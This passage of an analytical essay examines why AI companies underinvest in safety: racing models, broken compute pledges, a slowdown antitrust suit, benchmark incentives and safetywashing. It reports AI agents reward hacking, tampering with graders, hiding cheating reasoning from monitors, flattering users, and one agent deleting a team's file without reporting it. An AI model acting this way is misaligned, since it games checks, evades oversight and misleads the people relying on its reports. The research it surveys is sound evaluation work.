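Racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. Gan explains the difference by how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. Under the common rule, the delay must reduce total hazard over the period by 0.25 percent, while a racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.25 percent.

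Ordinary impatience accounts for the 0.25 percent and affects both. Another 0.5 arises because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it requires three times the reduction before it will wait. The remaining 7.5 comes from competition between the laboratories. A month's head start improves a laboratory's odds against each of its two rivals by roughly 7.5 percent, and the prize makes up half of the total value at stake (7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5).

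This supports the conclusion of the two-company example, that the contest matters more than the shared risk, but the support is weaker than it looks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing laboratories spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 7.5 is what the contest would have to contribute if all those figures were right. It also depends on the level of danger. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the contest explains 44 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent in the main version. (Both are averages, because the answer depends on whether the contest or the sharing of risk is removed first.)

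For the 25 percent version, Gan readjusts the contest so that the laboratories still spend half their computing power on capability. The comparison therefore can't show whether companies that expected more danger would slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's model is better suited to that question.

Gan also tests a rule that every laboratory must raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The laboratories respond by racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 percent. More safety research helps, but competition can cancel part of the gain. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because in this version capability research takes the remaining 75 percent of computing power and leaves none for customers. The laboratories lose no income by this, since in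 the model they earn nothing until the end.

The other way to slow the race in Gan's model is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, laboratories publish late and only in part. Immediate publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

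### OpenAI's promised computing power

OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety is a good test of whether safety research loses out inside a company. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a *Fortune* report that OpenAI had broken the promise. Jan Leike, who co-led the safety team that OpenAI later disbanded, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. We would expect this if companies put work with a launch date ahead of research without one.

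Internal politics may also have played a part, since the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had joined the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much computing power the team received.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, and OpenAI was about to acquire much more. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would equal 5 percent of the company's total after one year and a little over 1 percent after two. OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share of its computing power fell steadily. That would have been harder if OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had each year.

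### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

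The careful company in the two-company example can reason this way, since it gets 18 against a careless rival and could get 30 by becoming careless itself. If every company does the same, each gets 30 when it could have had 45. Critics made a related complaint in November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

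In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace a common rule would set while its rivals respond freely, risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would if the rule bound all three. By Gan's formulas, the laboratory that slowed would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to roughly 1 percent. But the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 57 percent. A company that cared mainly about the public might consider that reduction well worth the loss of its business.

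Anthropic could reply that the three laboratories in the model are equally careful, so it makes no difference which of them leads, whereas the company believes that in reality it does. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can raise standards across the industry. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement is partly about whether Anthropic's influence on other companies reduces risk by more than its presence in the race adds, which neither side has measured.

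### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

If no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals, the obvious remedy is to slow down together. Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), calling for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, publicly agreed the same day.

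Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

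Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to each company deciding separately to slow down. Competition discourages that option most. The plaintiffs' own evidence includes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the plaintiffs win, then unless the government steps in, companies could lawfully slow down only by deciding to separately, which the race argument predicts they won't do. Even an unsuccessful suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage talks with rivals about slowing down.

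It is less clear that subscribers would lose from a slowdown. Gan points out that a common rule would move computing power from capability research to serving customers. Subscribers might get more use out of current models but wait longer for better ones, and Gan does not claim to know whether they would be better off overall.

The public statements were not binding either. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about cases where the danger is high enough and the firms can see each other's progress. Their result is a reason to value another of Amodei's proposals, to place outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who could make progress harder to hide if they were allowed to report it.

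Some critics suspect that a slowdown would mostly protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it at the time. He also questions whether the industry should police itself. One way to judge a proposed slowdown is to compare it with the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader pauses until the firm behind catches up. A plan that paused every firm at once would instead preserve the leader's advantage.

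### Safety work that pays

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and competitors then copy those practices. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

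Reputation can change the outcome of the race even if a careful company remains less likely to win than a careless one. In the two-company example, with a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100, the careful company wins 30 percent of the time against a careless rival. If a better reputation raised that above 43 percent, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, because the reduction in risk would be worth more to the company than its remaining disadvantage. This works only for precautions that recruits and customers can see and understand.

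Delaney and colleagues examined what reasons companies have to do different kinds of safety research. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and considered how research on each topic might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

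| Kind of research | Papers | Main reasons for or against, from a company's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures and opens high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help to satisfy regulators and support claims of safety |
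| Honesty | 3 | Would make products more reliable, but some methods are still very theoretical |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it could make AI agents less useful |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law, but does little for usefulness |
| Safety by design | 2 | A long-term bet on replacing present methods |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could alarm the public and invite regulation or lawsuits |
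| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Nobody knows which company to blame when they go wrong |
| Control of untrusted systems | 0 | Has little publicity value and implies that models may disobey |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately build with a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, in order to study it. The top four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have fairly direct commercial reasons to work on most of them. The match isn't perfect, since Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect the company's own history and values. They also counted only published work, and relied on their own judgement of the incentives without interviewing the companies' managers.

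Most of the safety research that companies publish therefore also helps them sell products, or at least avoid trouble. This weakens the claim that companies have no reason to work on safety. It also makes the total amount of safety research a poor guide to whether anyone is working on the unprofitable parts.

Delaney and colleagues expected three neglected topics to stay unattractive to companies: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They seem to have been too pessimistic about model organisms. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it, and OpenAI researchers studied how training a model on bad advice in one area can make it misbehave in others. Such work became easier to justify as models grew capable enough to show worrying behaviour without much prompting.

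Studying interactions between AI systems has become more pressing too, because companies now deploy thousands of partly autonomous agents at once, as Mills reports. It is still hard to assign blame when agents from several companies are involved, but a company has a much clearer reason to study interactions among its own agents. The commercial case for evaluations has also become stronger. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for external audits of their safety controls.

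Liability could in principle reward care more broadly, by making companies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. In the two-company example, it would raise the cost of a catastrophe from 100 towards the 286 at which taking care is always worthwhile. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat is weakest for the largest disasters. Liability can also discourage research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company which has demonstrated a flaw in its own models may be more likely to be found negligent if that flaw later causes harm. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that it not look for flaws. For that reason, Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments, philanthropists and universities support the topics that companies avoid, though academic researchers have career incentives of their own.

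## How benchmarks, disclosure and academic credit favour capability work

University researchers have to show that their work succeeded. In machine learning they usually do this with a benchmark, a standard test that gives every system a score. Capability is easier to score than safety, so capability researchers can usually show progress sooner. This favours capability work even if no employer, funder or journal prefers it.

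### Why a shared score speeds up research

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks to DARPA, the American defence research agency and a main funder of early AI. Researchers had promised machines that could translate languages or recognise objects within a few years. In 1966 two of them assigned students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. Nothing came close to working, and DARPA's staff later struggled to tell whether the field had progressed at all. In the late 1980s the agency settled on a fixed format, giving researchers a specific problem and public data for building a solution, then scoring the results on data they had not seen. Modern benchmarks add a public leaderboard.

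A researcher with an idea for making a model better at recognising objects can download the data and the leading team's code, add the idea and run the test. They may know by the evening whether the score went up. If it did, other teams can check the result and build on it the next day.

*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) credits this cycle with much of the speed of recent AI progress. Donoho argues that a field moves fastest when researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun, and compete on a public score, and that fields doing only two of these move noticeably more slowly. Computing power also grew enormously over the same period, which makes the causes hard to separate. But Donoho points out that similar competitions had already taken face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance, using methods older than deep learning.

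Shared scores also make credit easy to assign. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method mainly by beating the best existing score. An unknown student with enough computing power can do that as well as a famous professor. The rewards can be as large as a Nobel Prize, which John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won in 2024 for models that far outperformed every earlier method on a benchmark for predicting protein structure.

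Benchmark scores are less reliable than they look. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas over leaderboard gains, cites evidence that a method's rank often depends on which test set researchers happen to use. Random variation between training runs can also be larger than the improvement a paper reports. Many results are therefore less useful to science, but they may still help researchers' careers, because a gain can be published long before anyone discovers that it was noise.

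### Why many safety properties lack a good score

A benchmark score is a model's average error on the test questions. People want to know its expected error, which is the average over all the questions it might be asked in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which the first is a good estimate of the second. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The questions must be independent random draws from the population of interest, and there must be enough of them. A test of reading handwritten digits can come close to meeting these conditions, but many safety tests can't.

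Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. Suppose a chatbot gives a suicidal user dangerous encouragement once in every 10,000 such conversations. A test of 1,000 such conversations has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. The worst outcomes, such as losing control of a powerful system, have no past cases to sample from.

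Other properties, such as fairness, change meaning with the setting. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, notes that a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not apply to medical diagnosis. A developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which applications its customers will build, so it is unclear what situations the test questions should cover.

Some harms also take too long to appear in a quick test. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion app. Some users went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or rely on the chatbot. A test could try to shorten this process. A benchmark called INTIMA sends models 368 prompts like those a person seeking companionship might write, and sorts the replies by whether they encourage attachment or maintain boundaries. In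 the four models tested, replies that encouraged attachment were more common. INTIMA is inexpensive to run and lets people compare models, but it measures only the models' replies, not how they affect readers.

A safety method can also lower a model's scores on popular benchmarks. Stanford HAI reports cases in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and gains in privacy reduced fairness. *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 analysis, adds that when a benchmark averages several tasks, doing badly on one can sharply lower a model's ranking. A method that made a model much safer but worse at one popular task could therefore look like a failure.

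Some safety tests avoid these difficulties. Testers can measure fairly uniformly whether a model refuses dangerous requests or resists *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make it break its rules. Stanford HAI finds that developers still vary widely in whether and how they report such results, so measurement problems explain only part of why public reporting is incomplete.

### What developers publish

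The AI Index checked which benchmarks developers reported for seven leading models from 2025, out of nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks. The capability benchmarks cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, while the responsible AI benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, security and manipulation.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
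|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results (57 percent) and 5 of the 63 possible responsible AI results (8 percent). Only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two responsible AI results. The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the contrast. The bias test, for example, dates from 2021, and a developer has little reason to run it if it has a better test of its own.

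Stanford HAI warns that the empty cells don't necessarily mean that developers ignore these problems. The companies run internal evaluations, attack their own models and test their alignment, but they rarely report the results on a common set of tests. A customer can therefore see which of two models is better at programming, but often not which is more likely to manipulate people. If nobody can make that comparison, a company whose model does badly on manipulation has little to fear from rivals. The best-known public comparison sites don't solve this problem, because most of their tests, too, measure reasoning, programming and mathematics.

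The models in the table are about a year old, but outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that most safety data still came from the developers themselves in December 2026. Longer safety reports for new models would not solve this if every company designed its own tests.

Companies have also become less open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition introduced new questions and added companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Stanford HAI lists training data, computing power and effects after release among the largest gaps in disclosure. The gap on effects after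 release matters most for interaction research, because outsiders can't easily study how a product changes its users' lives if the company reveals little about how people use it.

### What earns academic credit

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Only 15 percent explained how the work met a social need, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. The most common justifications for the work were performance, generality, efficiency and novelty. The papers date from 2019 or earlier, before chatbots were popular and before one of the conferences began asking for statements about social impact. The study also covers only highly cited papers, so it can't show that papers with other values received fewer citations.

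*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the problems with AI testing, quotes the sociologists Koch and Peterson on how benchmarks affect careers. They argue that if scientists can win prestigious publications only by beating the best score, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". This claim about incentives is argued rather than measured, and it applies to unfamiliar capability methods as much as to safety research. A safety researcher who can show that a model's score on a dataset has improved can satisfy reviewers in the usual way.

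Silva's count of conference papers is consistent with this, since safety papers multiplied but nearly all relied on automated metrics and hardly any on human studies. The problem may be that reviewers are used to safety research that resembles capability research, more than that they reject safety research.

Citations offer some direct evidence about academic credit. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities in their study. Famous companies attract citations on any topic, though. After allowing for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 percent.

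The figures also omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which is probably the best example of successful safety research. It had about 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's research in the data combined. But its method made chatbots much more useful as well as safer, so its citation count is weak evidence of how much credit a method would earn if it only reduced harm.

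Strauss and colleagues also looked at papers on risks and settings that matter once a system is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and manipulation. These papers made up about 6 percent of the universities' generative AI papers and 6 percent of their citations. For companies, both figures were 4 percent. On average, papers on these subjects were therefore cited about as often as other papers from the same kind of institution.

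University papers on how models influence people, grouped with a few on models that cheat, were cited less than average. By the study's figures, 16 such papers received about 12 citations each, compared with an average of 22 for all the universities' generative AI papers. At companies, six such papers received about 97 each, compared with an average of 78. One popular paper could change either result, and recent papers have had less time to collect citations. The samples are too small to show that interaction research earns less credit, but they don't rule it out.

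Hiring and peer review may matter more to a young researcher than citations. The claim that safety or interaction research earns less credit in these settings usually rests on researchers' accounts of their own experience. Such accounts can be accurate, but they can't show how a similar capability researcher would have fared. A better test would compare the reviews and job offers received by researchers in both groups who have similar records.

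### Using scores to improve behaviour

If scores direct effort towards capability, better scores might also direct it towards safety. One 2026 argument is that safety researchers should build many more public tests that measure behaviour, such as how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong. The tester puts each model in many situations, and a judge, often another language model with written criteria, decides whether it behaved badly in each one. Averaging these judgements gives a score that can be compared across models and over time.

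On this argument, behaviour is a better target for benchmarks than capability because capability will keep rising anyway. Flattery, for example, could rise or fall because developers have reasons to push it either way, and no company wants to be publicly ranked as the most flattering. Outsiders also add more by testing behaviour, since companies already test capability thoroughly and may avoid publishing tests of behaviour where their interests conflict with their users'.

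The pressure works only if customers care about the result. They have an obvious reason to avoid an agent that fakes its work, but they may be less worried about a chatbot that flatters them, especially if they enjoy the flattery.

A benchmark's scoring rule also affects what developers have a reason to improve. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. Another gets the same 60 right but guesses at the other 40 and gets 10 of them right. On an ordinary accuracy test, the guesser scores 70 and the cautious model 60. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that Stanford HAI describes, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. There the cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser drops to 40 because it loses 30 points for its wrong answers. A developer who wants to rank higher on this benchmark therefore has a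 reason to make its model decline questions instead of guessing.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, applies the idea to many kinds of behaviour. It has 17 benchmarks, including tests of flattery, manipulative design and resistance to misuse. One measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with repeated runs. Faisal reports that one agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without mentioning it.

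| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test covered 20 models, including four open-weight models that cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs. The estimates are imprecise (Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

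Cheating rates vary widely among models from the same company, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. Crediting safety work for the lower rates would require knowing whether cheating falls anyway as models become more capable.

No single test identifies the safest model. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. A company choosing an agent to handle email from strangers might reasonably give that result more weight than the cheating score.

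Whether an AI agent cheats can depend as much on its setting as on the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents had no earlier work to copy and knew that passing the visible tests would be enough, 33 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, and 34 percent even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A low cheating rate among agents tested alone could therefore be very misleading about how the same agents would behave in a team.

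### The risk of training to the test

A public ranking gives developers a reason to improve their models' test scores, even if the models behave no better outside the test. Suppose a model cheats on 20 percent of real tasks, and its developer trains it on scenarios that closely resemble those in a well-known test. Its cheating rate might fall to 2 percent on the test but only to 15 percent on real tasks. A rival model that cheats 5 percent of the time on both would then rank lower, even though it cheats a third as often on real tasks.

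Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This helps, but a developer that knows roughly what a test covers can still train on similar tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a score can still be useful when a model and its test are not fully independent, though testers may need much more data to be confident in it.

Keeping test questions secret can also slow safety research. In Donoho's account, fast research depends on outsiders being able to download a test and rerun it within minutes. If the questions are private, a university team can't check its new safety method overnight without the testing company's help. Safety researchers could partly solve this by publishing some scenarios for practice and keeping others private for the final score, as DARPA did with its data.

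Outsiders must also trust whoever holds the private questions. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the independence rules of a different body, the AI Evaluator Forum, partly because their employment check misses pending job offers and they can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models. An evaluator that sells to developers has a similar reason not to offend them. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment, which makes favouritism easier to notice but doesn't let outsiders repeat the tests.

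Training a model against a test of cheating may also teach it to hide the cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, reports that agents sometimes reason explicitly about how to fool the program that grades them. It also cites a finding that 72 percent of cheating episodes came with a written rationale. Testers can use this reasoning to catch cheating, so a model that stopped writing it down could get a better score without cheating any less.

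Using more than one kind of test makes these problems easier to spot. In its evaluations, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to check agents' reasoning and actions for steps that broke the rules. AISI tested this monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. A model trained only for Gray Swan's scenarios might still do badly in AISI's evaluations, so agreement between the two would be better evidence than either score alone.

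The most useful comparison would be between benchmark scores and behaviour in real use. Customers tend to notice an inflated capability score quickly because the model fails at work they are paying for, but an inflated safety score may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. Developers have records of what their systems do every day, but Strauss and colleagues point out that independent researchers have mostly had to rely on press reports of incidents and small collections of chat logs.

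## Whether progress in capability also makes models safer

The main objection to the idea of a gap is that better models are often safer in everyday use. A model that interprets instructions more accurately is less likely to do something its user didn't want. A model with more knowledge makes fewer factual mistakes and can help researchers look for faults in later models. If capability research improves safety this much, it makes little sense to treat the two budgets as opposed.

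Hendrycks and Mazeika accept part of the objection. They note that an AI agent that understands the world better is less likely to do damage by accident, and one that plans further ahead may avoid actions it can't reverse. But a more intelligent model is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm, and harder to stop if it pursues a harmful goal of its own. Greater capability could therefore improve some safety properties and worsen others.

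### Comparing safety scores with capability scores

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure which properties improve as models become more capable. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to the same average and spread so that hard and easy tests would count equally.

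Models that do well in mathematics usually do well in medicine too, so one number can capture much of the information in 12 scores. The team calculated this number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most among the models. The team used this sum, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models, as each model's capability score. For example, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

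The team then ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer. A benchmark's *capability correlation* measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is 100 percent if the orders are identical, −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the bottom two, the correlation is 80 percent.

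For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 82 percent, and the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low, which is sensible because chance alone can produce correlations almost that large among 26 models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capability correlation |
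|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Keeps to its rules when attacked | −31.4% |
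| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose with capability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about any model now in use.

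A high correlation between capability and scores on a safety benchmark can mean that models become safer in some respect as they improve, or that the benchmark is just another measure of capability. ETHICS seems to measure capability, because a model can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. On MACHIAVELLI, which tests what models do, the more capable models tended to score worse. Better scores on TruthfulQA are closer to a real improvement, because someone with a medical question is better off with a true answer, whether or not we call that safety.

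Ren and colleagues largely agree with the objection where greater capability improves a safety property. They advise safety researchers to work instead on the problems that larger models will still have.

Flattery was one of those, and it was almost as strongly linked to capability in base models (−65.6 percent), which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. People's preference for agreeable answers therefore can't fully explain the link. The result for biological weapons is less surprising, because the benchmark uses knowledge as its measure of danger, and more capable models have more knowledge. Developers can weaken that link, but they have to do extra work to remove the knowledge or train the model to refuse.

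The correlations between capability and safety don't show that one causes the other. Companies that could afford large models may also have spent more on safety training, which could account for part of the larger models' apparent safety.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and always assigns 60 percent confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated. One that answers 90 percent correctly but always assigns 95 percent confidence is more accurate but overconfident.

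The overconfident model nevertheless does better on a common measure called the Brier score, with 0.0925 against the cautious model's 0.24, where lower is better. The score is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 for the cautious model and 0.0025 for the overconfident one. The second shrinks as a model gets more answers right. It is 0.24 for the cautious model and 0.09 for the overconfident one, so the difference in accuracy outweighs the difference in calibration. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy among chat models, while a measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 20.1 percent. A company could use the Brier score to present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one.

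Benchmarks can also lose their value as measures of safety. Some tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 their scores followed capability closely. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

More recent results are also mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief. When a false belief was attributed to a third person, newer models were right 95 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for older ones. When users stated the false belief as their own, newer models were right only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for older ones.

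Stronger models don't reliably do better on AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, which include those it declines. The rate rose with model size across three Anthropic models, from 26 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 46 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 61 percent for Opus 4.6. Opus may still give fewer wrong answers overall, because it can answer more questions correctly, but it is less likely than the smaller models to decline when it can't.

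### Why capability gains get called safety

*Safetywashing* means presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues give an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that names a person is probably relying on a stereotype. Others, included for comparison, do contain the answer. Scores on this second group had a capability correlation of 76.8 percent, so they mostly measured reading ability. Google DeepMind reported these scores as a safety result.

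Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability progress can be treated as safety progress. People tend to assume that anything from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety research. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators or the public are watching, and can choose safety metrics that improve with every new model. Researchers who need grants can describe ordinary capability work in the language of safety. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure how often any of them applies.

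The third explanation complicates the claim that capability research gets all the rewards. If funders offer more money for safety, they also give researchers more reason to relabel their existing work as safety research. Some of the growth in safety papers that Silva counted could be relabelling, which is hard to detect in a count based on abstracts.

One remedy would be to compare safety methods only on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this rule would last, because later papers in image recognition moved away from measures that controlled for accuracy. They prefer benchmarks with the control built into the formula, and want designers of new safety tests to report how closely scores on those tests correlate with capability.

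### Doing better than the default

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed judging individual safety research methods by whether they improve safety "more than it would have been improved by default".

Suppose that among ordinary models, every 10 points of extra capability bring 5 points of extra safety. If a new training method raises capability by 10 points and safety by 5, the safety gain is no more than the extra capability would normally bring, so the method itself has added nothing. If a second method raises capability by 2 points and safety by 8, the extra capability accounts for 1 point of the safety gain and the method itself for the other 7.

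Training on human feedback gets a mixed result by this criterion. The benchmarks that measure whether people like a model's answers mostly follow capability, and Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models outscored many chat models on MT-Bench. A higher preference score is therefore weak evidence of added safety. Calibration got worse between base and chat models, with the error rising by 11.5 percent on average. (Chat models go through several kinds of training, so human feedback may not be the only cause.)

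Human feedback does better on refusals. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability in the 2024 data, so if human feedback teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, it improves safety in a way that greater capability alone did not. Much depends on what developers ask people to judge. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted models to learn from lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of from preferences about summaries and code.

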